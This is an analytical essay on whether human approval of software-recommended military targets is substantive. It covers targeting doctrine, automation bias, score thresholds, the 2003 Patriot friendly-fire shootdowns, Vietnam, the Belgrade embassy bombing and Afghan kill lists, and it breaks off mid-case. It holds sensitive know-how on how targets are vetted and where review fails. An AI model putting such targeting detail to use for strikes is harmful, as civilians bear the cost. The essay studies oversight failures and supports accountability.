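# Human Approval of AI-Recommended Military Targets, and What Happens to It as Volume Grows

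## How a target is nominated, checked and approved

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and assessing the results. Over the past decade, several armed forces have adopted software that analyses drone video, satellite images, intercepted communications and databases, and recommends specific people, buildings or vehicles to strike. Israeli forces have used two such systems in Gaza, Lavender and the Gospel, and US forces reportedly used another, the Maven Smart System, in the 2026 war with Iran. The armed forces say that the software only recommends targets and that a human approves each one.

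A target nomination is a proposal, from a person or from software, to strike a given person, object or place. Approval is the recorded human decision that lets the nomination go forward. The record shows that somebody decided, but not whether the decision could have gone the other way. A review is substantive if the reviewer has the time, information, skill and authority to reject wrong nominations, and does reject them. It is nominal if staff record it as done but it has little chance of stopping a wrong nomination. Judging whether a review was substantive or nominal requires knowing what the person approving looks at. By the time a nomination reaches a commander, many other people have already made smaller decisions about it.

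### From sensor data to a target list

Public documents describe the US procedure fairly clearly. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for joint targeting, divides the cycle into six phases: the commander's guidance, the development of targets, the choice of weapons, the commander's decision, the attack, and the assessment of its results. Other armed forces have their own rules, and doctrine describes how a staff is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works in a given war, but this is still the best available description of the process.

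Suppose drone video and a few intercepted calls suggest that a two-storey building on the edge of a town is a rocket workshop. Traditionally, an intelligence analyst watching the video or reading the intercepts would notice this first, but software has taken on more of this step than of any other. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists detecting patterns, combining data from many sensors and identifying friendly and enemy forces among the tasks that military software can now help with. The first suggestion that the building matters may therefore come from an analyst, or from a program that has linked a truck, a phone and an address.

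Identification comes next, and it is harder than detection. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates a target's physical characteristics, which people or sensors can observe, from its functional ones, or what it does. An analyst with decent imagery can see a two-storey building with a loading door, but has to infer that people build rockets inside it. The Air Force acknowledges that conclusions about function can rest on speculation and much reasoning from indirect signs. Software can compare the building's traffic and communications with those of known workshops, but its conclusion is also an inference.

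An analyst then opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the intelligence, operational and legal information about the building. The building goes on a list of nominations, and after more research and a quality check it moves to a list of candidates. At this point the commander may ask the intelligence agencies for a second look, called vetting. Under the doctrine as written in 2018, before anyone had to plan for thousands of nominations, vetting was optional and the agencies' answers did not limit the commander's authority to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against requiring vetting for every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases.

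After any vetting, a board decides whether to validate the candidate target. Its members ask whether the target fits the commander's guidance and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). A validated target joins the joint target list, or a restricted list if conditions apply to attacking it. The Joint Chiefs caution commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective. This is sensible advice if the targets are parts of one system, such as a power network, but it also means that a reviewer who doubts one target may disrupt a plan that colleagues have built around it.

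A 230-page Pentagon manual on target development acknowledges, in bold type, that failures of diligence can in extreme cases cause strategic damage to the United States and its allies (Aftergood 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

### Protected places, civilian harm and legal advice

The next check is whether the building is on the no-strike list, a database of places that forces must not attack. The core categories in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) include hospitals, civilian schools, refugee camps, dams, water supply, religious sites and diplomatic missions. Each regional command keeps its own list, and staff must check every target against the latest version before an attack. Software does this well because the task is to match coordinates. But the check protects a place only if someone has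 entered it in the list at the right location and in time. The Joint Chiefs note that delays in passing on changes raise the risk of unintended harm.

The list reflects policy as well as law, so an attack on a listed place is not always a violation of law. Germany pointed this out in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016). A listed school can also lose its protection if fighters use it to store weapons, and the regional commander or a designated representative may then approve an attack on it.

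An analyst next estimates how many civilians the attack might hurt. The American method has five levels. At the lower levels, the analyst works out which civilian objects lie within reach of the weapon's effects and whether another weapon, fuze or aimpoint would spare them. At the fifth, the analyst estimates casualties from data such as population density tables. If the estimate exceeds a cutoff set in advance by the operation's rules, the decision goes up the chain of command, as far as the Secretary of Defense or the President. The analyst works from a map with circles on it and a picture of the area. Under the 2015 instruction, the picture should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver and nothing suggests that the surroundings have changed. It may therefore not show that a family moved in last month.

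Accredited software can run much of this calculation. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), which cites a newer edition of the instruction from July 2024, describes a five-day course with two exams, each with a pass mark of 80 per cent. The introduction to automated tools lasts an hour, comes after the exams and does not count towards qualification. In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told analysts and commanders not to mistake the calculation's results for "ground truth".

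A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander on the law and the rules of engagement. The lawyer reads much the same folder as everyone else. Software can assemble that folder faster and fill in more of it, but if the folder lists a building as a rocket workshop, the lawyer will normally assume that it is one when giving advice.

### The decision, the attack and the assessment

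For planned targets, the commander formally decides on a list. The air, land and naval components of the force nominate targets, and staff merge the nominations into a draft in order of priority. They then draw a line across the draft where aircraft and munitions are likely to run out. Software can help rank targets and match weapons to them. The commander approves the draft, rejects it or approves it with changes. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, targeting staff condense each target's folder into a short brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan. Commanders may also delegate the authority to validate targets and approve the list.

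A commander running a theatre can't read every target folder, so the process relies on people lower in the chain of command having done so. The statement "a human approved the target" can therefore be true of someone who agreed to a ranked list based on a briefing.

Orders then go to the units, whose planners work out routes, timing and weapons. Before the attack, the force is supposed to establish positive identification by observing and analysing the target's characteristics, by eye or by sensor. A crew or controller may have live video. Image-recognition software can pick out and follow an object in that video, and the human looks at what it has marked. If the identification fails or the situation has changed, the crew or controller can still call off the attack.

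After a strike, analysts assess the damage from video and later imagery, again using software to compare the pictures. They first confirm that the weapon hit and estimate the physical damage, then later assess what the enemy has lost and whether civilians were harmed. A collapsed roof looks the same whether or not the building held rockets, so a misidentified target can go undetected and the strike can be recorded as a success.

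### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

The rocket workshop is a planned target because staff found it in advance. Doctrine calls this process deliberate targeting. It can take days or months, and some target databases exist before a war begins. Dynamic targeting handles targets that appear or change during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. The two differ in timing. The U.S. Air Force notes that planned targets aren't necessarily fixed, since planners can often schedule an attack on something that moves.

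A launcher that appears on a road goes through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Fixing it means confirming what and where it is, and the "target" step combines validation, the harm estimate, the restrictions and the approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold that the same general standards of diligence apply, but accept that staff may know less about such a target before attacking it. In the extreme case they describe, a single aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon and does everything from detection to attack, with a "much abbreviated" process of coordination and approval.

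Part of targeting was always hurried, even before software was used. Software can bring similar speed to the slower, planned part, so that a staff produces planned targets at something like the rate of targets of opportunity.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system finds, ranks or describes possible targets but does not fire weapons; a human decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, as usually defined, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone has activated it. Lavender, the Gospel and Maven are decision-support systems, so much of the public argument about "killer robots" does not apply to them.

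The distinction between a system that needs human approval to strike a target and one that doesn't is clear on paper, but in practice it depends on the human being able to refuse. If the approver accepts every recommendation, both systems will strike the same targets, and the only difference will be who is responsible. That may matter a great deal to a court, but less to the people being attacked.

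The main reason to expect reviewers to accept too many recommendations is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, the program marks a building as a workshop, and the reviewer approves it despite laundry on the balcony. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because no alert came. For example, the program shows no school near the target, so nobody looks for one. Good software can make this bias worse, because someone who has seen it be right many times has little reason to check the next recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more such errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

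People also make the opposite mistake and reject machine advice that is better than their own judgment, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the USS *Vincennes* as an example. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, and the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down.

How soldiers behave with present-day systems is much less certain. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a hypothetical identification task, then offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them revise their answers. The cadets showed less bias than comparable members of the public in nine countries. This is mildly encouraging about training, but the participants were students taking a survey with a median length of 12 minutes, so the result is weak evidence of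 how an officer would behave at the end of a shift with a queue of real nominations.

### Scores, thresholds and what a reviewer can add

Many of these systems attach a confidence score to each nomination, a number meant to show how likely the nomination is to be right. Ideally, nine in ten of the nominations that score 0.9 would be right. The scores may not be that reliable, and someone has to compare them with the truth to find out. People also choose the threshold, the score above which a person or object is put forward as a target, though those who later review the nominations may have had no part in choosing it.

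Two quantities describe how well this process performs. The share correct is the fraction of nominations in which the system has identified the target correctly (statisticians call this positive predictive value). The catch rate is the fraction of wrong nominations that the human reviewer rejects.

As a made-up example, suppose a system scores 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters. With a high threshold, it nominates 1,200 of the fighters and 196 of the other 98,000 people, so 86 per cent of its 1,396 nominations are correct. The commander wants more targets, so staff lower the threshold. The system then nominates 1,800 fighters and 1,960 people who are not fighters, and only 48 per cent of its 3,760 nominations are correct. About three quarters of the additional nominations are wrong, even though the software is the same.

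Now put a reviewer at the end. If p is the share correct before review and c is the catch rate, and if the reviewer lets every correct nomination through, the share correct after review is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the 1,960 wrong nominations lets 196 through, and the share of targets that are correct rises from 48 per cent before review to 90 per cent after it. A reviewer who catches 10 per cent lets 1,764 through, and the share rises to about 51 per cent. In either case, the reviewer has approved every target that goes forward, and an official could give the same public assurance.

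The catch rate is not enough by itself, however. A reviewer who rejected every second nomination unread would catch about half of the wrong ones but also discard about half of the right ones, so the share correct would stay at 48 per cent. To raise that share, the reviewer has to tell right nominations from wrong ones, which requires information that the software did not have or did not use properly.

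### Approving a strike and verifying a target

This is why it matters whether the human is verifying the target's identity or approving the strike. Verification establishes that the building really is a workshop, or that the man really is the commander named on the folder. The person who approves the strike judges whether attacking this target, with this weapon, at this time, is lawful and worth doing. That judgment depends on the verification, but different people may do the two tasks on different days, and software can take over verification while a human still approves the strikes.

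The existing division of labour makes that substitution easy to miss. In the 2015 instruction on harm estimates, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the first of the five questions an analyst must ask, to reflect that positive identification is not primarily the analyst's job. This was reasonable, since a specialist in blast effects has no special knowledge of who lives where. The lawyer likewise advises on the facts as the folder presents them. The same instruction makes accurate identification an inherent responsibility of commanders, observers, intelligence analysts, weapons operators and several others. With so many people sharing the duty, each may assume that somebody else has carried it out.

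The timing of positive identification is also open to argument. American doctrine places it in the "fix" step, shortly before an attack. Italy, in its reservation to the NATO doctrine, accepted that identification must always happen during the execution phase only for dynamic targets, so a planned target's identity could be settled earlier. A final check through a drone's camera, if there is one, mostly confirms that the building is the one in the target folder. If a program wrongly inferred that the building was a workshop, the crew may see nothing on the screen that reveals the mistake.

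## What air defence showed: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system relied largely on a symbol on a screen to decide whether to fire. Of their eleven engagements, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two brought down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. Several inquiries followed, so the public record is unusually detailed, although the full American reports remain secret.

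### How a battery classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of missile launchers and a control station in a van, where two soldiers watch a display. When the radar picks up an object, the computer tracks it and compares its movement with programmed criteria. These include speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. The battery also sends a radio query, called IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code. A missing answer counts towards a hostile classification. The computer then marks the object on the display with a symbol showing how it has classified it.

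What happens next depends on the mode, as *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is full of other traffic and mistakes are much more likely. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His main complaint is that the automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

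In 2003, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 in the morning, local time. As the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the display showed one coming directly at the battery. An IFF query brought no reply, and the Patriot crew launched. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly. The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

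The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, while The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals. The board had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder, and Hawley's team had read American inquiry papers, so neither of their figures is easy to dismiss. Whichever figure is used, the crew had to work with what was already in the van.

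The crew had little information to go on. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. They could query the encrypted IFF Mode 4, but the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The board faulted the battery for this, but it also thought the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power, in which case a Mode 1 query might have gone unanswered too.

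Waiting would have been the crew's best check, since the board found that the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may lose its radar and possibly be killed. The board accepted that the crew had followed its rules of engagement. The Ministry of Defence did not say which mode the battery was in, so the public cannot tell whether the crew ordered the system to fire or let it engage automatically.

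### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

According to Hawley, Patriot units stayed in automatic mode after the Tornado's loss but put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

Eleven days later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order had the effect of a command to fire. He either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker and found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18, which was returning to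 its aircraft carrier.

US Central Command, which ran the war, released a summary of its investigation with a different emphasis. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation found that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The summary did not detail the violations or explain the misidentification. The two accounts would be consistent if both batteries had reported the same false track, but the public record does not establish that they did.

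It also does not give the time available for this decision. An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The F/A-18 shootdown is therefore a less clear example of deference than the Tornado shootdown, in which people accepted a wrong classification. By Hawley's account, the commander in the F/A-18 case was trying to keep a human decision in the process but failed because he misunderstood what the machine would do next. Both cases matter for targeting, because an approval step can exist only on paper when the person responsible does not know which action counts as approval.

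### Why the crews trusted the system

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success but found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, Patriot and other air-defence systems did not reliably share information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

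That protocol would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, nine ballistic missiles arrived over thirty days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force put the ratio at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even very accurate software can report many false missiles relative to the number of real ones. If it mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented figure), about four false missiles would have appeared during the war alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile symbols would have been wrong.

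Hawley traces this trust to the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army was so pleased with Patriot that it came to rely on the automatic mode without good reason. He warned about this in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but crew training never included this information. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He also notes that the Army's human-factors papers on Patriot never mentioned the USS *Vincennes* shootdown, which specialists had discussed widely since 1988.

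The general in charge of air defence had asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at staying vigilant in this way. Someone who only monitors a machine loses the practice and awareness needed to take over from it, and a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into what he called a "de facto fully automated system".

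Hawley had issued the warning, so he had an interest in being proved right. But the British board and the American task force, which didn't share his history with the system, also found that crews had learned to trust it. The three sources aren't fully independent, because the British shared information with US Army investigators, who also briefed the task force.

### Faulty equipment, missing links and loose rules

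Equipment failures explain much of the outcome without any appeal to psychology. The British board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit did not display. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence.

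Other failures occurred outside the van. Programmers had based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide. The British board said the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. The rules of engagement did not adequately protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified, and the planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft hadn't accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions. An early American account partly blamed the pilot. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft, but the British board later found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures.

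Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The coroner at the airmen's inquest was harsher, blaming "glaring failures" that led the battery to label the aircraft a missile (Irish Examiner, *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'*).

This reply correctly explains why the machine was wrong, but not why no human corrected the mistake, which is what the human is there to do. The faults are also connected, because a missing data link both worsens the classification and leaves the reviewer with less to check it against. Even Hawley gives the machine a large share of the blame. In a letter in *Controlling armed robots*, he says the core issue with Patriot was its inability to handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably, which poor crew training made worse.

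The equipment explanation is weaker for the F/A-18. If the display showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, a working transponder on White's aircraft might have made no difference.

A recent case shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of failure. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. Task & Purpose reported that Navy investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". But the ship's identification systems broke down eleven times a day on average, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

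### Five conditions for deference

The two shootdowns suggest five conditions under which human approval turns into deference to the system. The conditions come from very few cases, and none of the inquiries tested them separately.

The most obvious factor was the lack of time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had at most a minute to decide, by either of the figures based on the inquiry, and probably only a delay in firing would have saved the aircraft.

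The crew also had no independent way to check the Patriot system's conclusion, because the symbol, the track and the failed IFF query all reached them through that system. Checking with another radar or with headquarters would have helped them more than another minute with the same display.

The crew's limited view of how the system classified targets made this worse. The display showed a missile, but the crew could not easily tell that the computer's criteria were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. Part of the problem was training, since the Army later taught operators how to query the system about its classifications.

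Refusing to fire also seemed dangerous. An anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the battery itself, and commanders feared that ballistic missiles might carry chemical warheads. Crews could expect to suffer the consequences within seconds if they wrongly held fire, but might not learn for some time whom they had killed if they wrongly fired.

The last condition, little experience of the machine being wrong, has more mixed support. Training before the war neglected false alarms, and the crews did not hear about the misclassifications in tests. But GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, the Pentagon's account of the 1991 war, records that Patriots had already fired at false targets in that war. Some operators in 2003 also saw errors themselves. In a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, described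 crews wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real. Seeing the machine make mistakes may not help crews much if nobody has taught them how to recognise one when it matters.

All five conditions may also have applied to the nine engagements of real missiles. These conditions make people likely to accept the machine's answer, whether or not it is correct. When the answer is correct and time is short, a commander wants the crew to accept it, and Hawley himself thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a mass missile attack. The public record contains no count of the false tracks that crews recognised and refused to engage, so nobody outside the military can calculate what share of false tracks they caught.

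Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control the Army added after the shootdowns, called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. This dealt with the kind of accident that killed White. By itself, it would not have helped the Tornado's crew, because the Patriot's operators would still have had a missile symbol, no IFF reply and very little time. The Army also began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003 and to teach them that the system could be wrong. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

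### Where offensive targeting differs

Unlike a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile, someone who reviews an attack on a suspected rocket workshop is seldom in danger from the target. If they refuse and the software was right, the enemy keeps the workshop for another day, and other people may die as a result. Some attacks protect troops under fire, and those decisions are more like air defence.

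People approving ground targets can also often delay the decision. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this impractical against ballistic missiles, since there is often no time to ask permission. By contrast, staff working through a list of buildings can usually ask for another day of drone video. A person who moves house every night leaves less time, but still more than a minute. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for new information, because a misidentified family home will not correct the computer's mistake by moving, as the Tornado would have done by continuing its descent.

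These differences should make a careful review easier, but two others make it harder. A Patriot crew waits for one emergency, while a targeting staff may face a queue in which no single nomination seems exceptional, and the number of nominations can wear down attention. A mistake in targeting is also much easier to miss. When a Patriot destroys a friendly aircraft, the victim's squadron and family notice the loss, and investigators have wreckage to examine. The British inquiry into the Tornado took twelve months, according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. Central Command's report on White's death did appear, though it took more than twenty months, according to Ricks (2004) in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

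If a strike kills a stranger in a house that the target folder describes as a workshop, there may be no inquiry. If the damage assessment also misses the mistake, the reviewers who approved the strike will count it as another case where the software was right. The Army eventually learned from a fatal error that its air defence system was fallible, but in targeting the same kind of error can increase trust in the software.

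The five conditions can serve as tests for the modern cases if the questions fit this kind of work:

1. How long does a reviewer spend on each nomination, and can they take longer when something looks wrong?
2. Does the reviewer see any evidence about the target that did not pass through the software or come from the same data?
3. Can the reviewer find out which observations led to the nomination, and how staff chose the threshold?
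4. What happens to a reviewer who rejects a nomination that was right, compared with one who approves a nomination that was wrong?
5. How often has the reviewer seen the system make a mistake, whether through seeded errors (known wrong cases slipped into the queue) or through honest reports after strikes?

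## Pressure to produce targets before machine learning

Armed forces approved wrong targets long before they used software to propose targets. In Vietnam, Kosovo and Afghanistan, people assembled nominations from informers, maps and telephone records, and other people approved them. If approval was already a formality in those wars, algorithms cannot fully explain weak review today.

### Vietnam: body counts and the Phoenix programme

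The United States fought in Vietnam largely without front lines, so commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead instead of ground taken. Officers' careers could depend on the count, and units reported their own kills. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Only 2 per cent thought the body count a valid measure of progress, and about six in ten said that units often inflated it.

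The written rules of engagement in Vietnam protected civilians, but *A Rumor of War* (1977), by former Marine officer Philip Caputo, says the rule of thumb in the field was that any dead Vietnamese was Viet Cong. Under that rule, a wrongly killed farmer counted as a success, and nobody reading the reports could find the mistake. During an operation in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported almost 11,000 enemy dead but only about 750 captured weapons. *Newsweek*'s Kevin Buckley argued in 1972 that many of the dead were civilians. The military said troops had captured few weapons because they had killed many of the enemy at night or from the air, which made weapons hard to recover, and because many guerrillas carried none.

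The Phoenix programme resembled modern targeting more closely because it targeted named individuals. The CIA and US military advisers ran it with the South Vietnamese government against the Viet Cong's civilian organisation, which included tax collectors, recruiters and political officers. Informers, defectors and prisoners supplied names, and district offices compiled them into dossiers and lists. For 1969, the programme's managers set a national goal of about 1,800 people "neutralised" a month, which meant killed, captured or persuaded to defect.

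American directives barred US personnel from taking part in assassinations, and official policy preferred capture because a prisoner could provide information. Around 1970, officials also began counting prisoners only after they had been sentenced. But a district chief short of his quota could still arrest villagers on thin evidence, describe a minor sympathiser as an official, or add a man who had already died in a firefight.

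William Colby, who ran the wider pacification effort, told a House subcommittee in 1971 that the programme had recorded 20,587 deaths since 1968. He denied that it was an assassination programme and said most of these people had died in ordinary combat. That is a serious answer to the charge of murder, but it also makes the figure a poor measure of how well anyone reviewed the names, because officials could decide that a person had belonged to the organisation after that person was dead.

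### Kosovo: the wrong building in Belgrade

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its repression in Kosovo. WSWS (2000), a socialist news site, quotes a newspaper report that the CIA received a special request to help meet the "constant demand for new bombing targets". The agency did not normally prepare target nominations with coordinates by itself, and it picked only one target during the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA’s One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). On the night of 7 May, a US bomber attacked the coordinates the CIA had supplied and hit the Chinese embassy. The attack killed three people and injured 27, according to Dumbaugh's *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (2000).

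The fullest official account is *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, the testimony of CIA director Tenet (1999). The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. The CIA had its street address, but bombing it required coordinates, and none of the three maps in use showed the building. An intelligence officer therefore estimated its position with a land-navigation technique meant for locating distant objects approximately, and chose a building about 300 metres from the right one.

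The nomination then went through several checks:

- Three meetings at the CIA reviewed it, but nobody explained or questioned how the officer had found the location. The target folder carried no warning about it.
- Staff searched databases for embassies and other protected places nearby. The databases still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away.
- Reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made from the same information. Tenet called this check circular.

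John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told the same hearing that reviewers did not normally check whether the coordinates were right during the approval process. They assessed the target's military value and the harm an attack would do to its surroundings. In this case they had misidentified the building, but they noticed an athletic facility nearby and scheduled the attack for midnight partly so that the facility would be empty.

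Verification had failed at the first step, and each group that later approved the strike assumed that an earlier one had verified the target. Some CIA employees knew where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them. Analysts on the agency's Balkan task force followed an electronic discussion of the target but did not directly take part. According to the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), they had no special knowledge that would have let them correct the mistake.

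One intelligence officer did raise a doubt. His job had nothing to do with the target, but he heard of the nomination by chance and remembered that the procurement agency was a block away. He phoned the task force in Naples on 4 May and found supporting information that evening, but left for a training course without passing it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list. By the time he reached another officer in Naples, the bomber was on its way. The officers in Europe said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target.

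China rejected the American explanation. Its foreign ministry said the embassy had unmistakable markings and appeared on US maps, whereas Tenet said satellite images showed no flags, seals or clear markings. FAIR's *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation* recounts that *The Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* quoted NATO military sources who alleged that the United States had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav army signals. Tenet and Hamre denied this. If the allegation were true, the case would not be evidence of failed review, but the official account is much more detailed and embarrasses the agencies that gave it.

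Even on the official account, the bombing is only a partial example of pressure for numbers. The demand for targets led the CIA to take on work for which it had no written procedure. But its reviewers were handling one nomination, which had been in preparation for weeks. Tenet refused to blame time pressure or stretched resources, though he faulted the agencies for neglecting databases in favour of current operations. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that he had warned about the state of those databases two months before the bombing. More time to review the same folder would probably not have helped.

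Hamre also said the system for locating targets had worked for 99.9 per cent of those NATO hit. He counted about 30 cases of unintended damage in more than 9,300 strike sorties against over 900 targets. These figures suggest most nominations were good, but they don't measure how many bad ones the reviewers caught. As a remedy, Hamre proposed that target folders for buildings in cities should state how the analysts had found the location and how confident they were in it.

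### Afghanistan: the list and the telephones

In Afghanistan, the coalition kept a list of people to kill or capture, called the Joint Prioritized Effects List. *The Takhar Case* (Clark, 2014) cites a US Senate report that put the list at 367 names, including 50 people suspected of linking the drug trade with the insurgency. By September 2010 it had 744 names, according to a document leaked by Edward Snowden and described in The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*. Around that time General David Petraeus, the new commander, ordered a major expansion of the missions against these people, as CNAS's *Frontline* (2011) reports. John Nagl, a retired lieutenant colonel, called the command behind the missions "an almost industrial-scale counterterrorism killing machine" in Frontline's *Kill/Capture*.

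The pressure is visible in who was on the list, although The Intercept mentions no monthly quota like that of Phoenix. The list's compilers ranked people from one, the most important, to four. Of the 44 targets in Kunar province, one had the top rank and more than 80 per cent had rank three. A former member of the Navy's SEAL Team 6 told the *New York Times* that by 2010 his colleagues were "going after street thugs".

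The names came from informants, prisoners and, above all, telephones. Informants could have their own motives. Early in the war, a business rival falsely denounced a Kunar timber trader called Haji Matin as a militant. US forces bombed his home and killed several of his relatives, which led him to become a formidable insurgent leader. Years later, analysts included him in a chart of another target's associates, and his name helped to make the case against that target.

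A 2012 request to kill Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander, shows what the check involved on paper. It required signals intelligence that matched the target, a continuous video lock, visual identification within 24 hours of the strike and a low probability of harm to others. A bar in one corner, marked "Confidence Level", was numbered from one to ten, with a triangle between nine and ten. According to The Intercept, the document did not explain how anyone had arrived at that rating. A drone then killed a man the operators had identified as Munib, but the slide recording the strike still listed confirmation as pending. NATO later announced that Munib had died in an operation on a different date, so the public cannot tell whether the rating was justified.

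Drone operators could meet all these conditions and still kill the wrong man if he was carrying the phone that analysts had attributed to the target.

### The Takhar strike of September 2010

Kate Clark (2011), a researcher at the Afghanistan Analysts Network, concluded in *The Takhar attack* that US special forces killed Zabet Amanullah in Takhar province on 2 September 2010, believing they were attacking Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor there. According to Clark, Amanullah was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. He was working as a parliamentary candidate's election agent and travelling in a campaign convoy.

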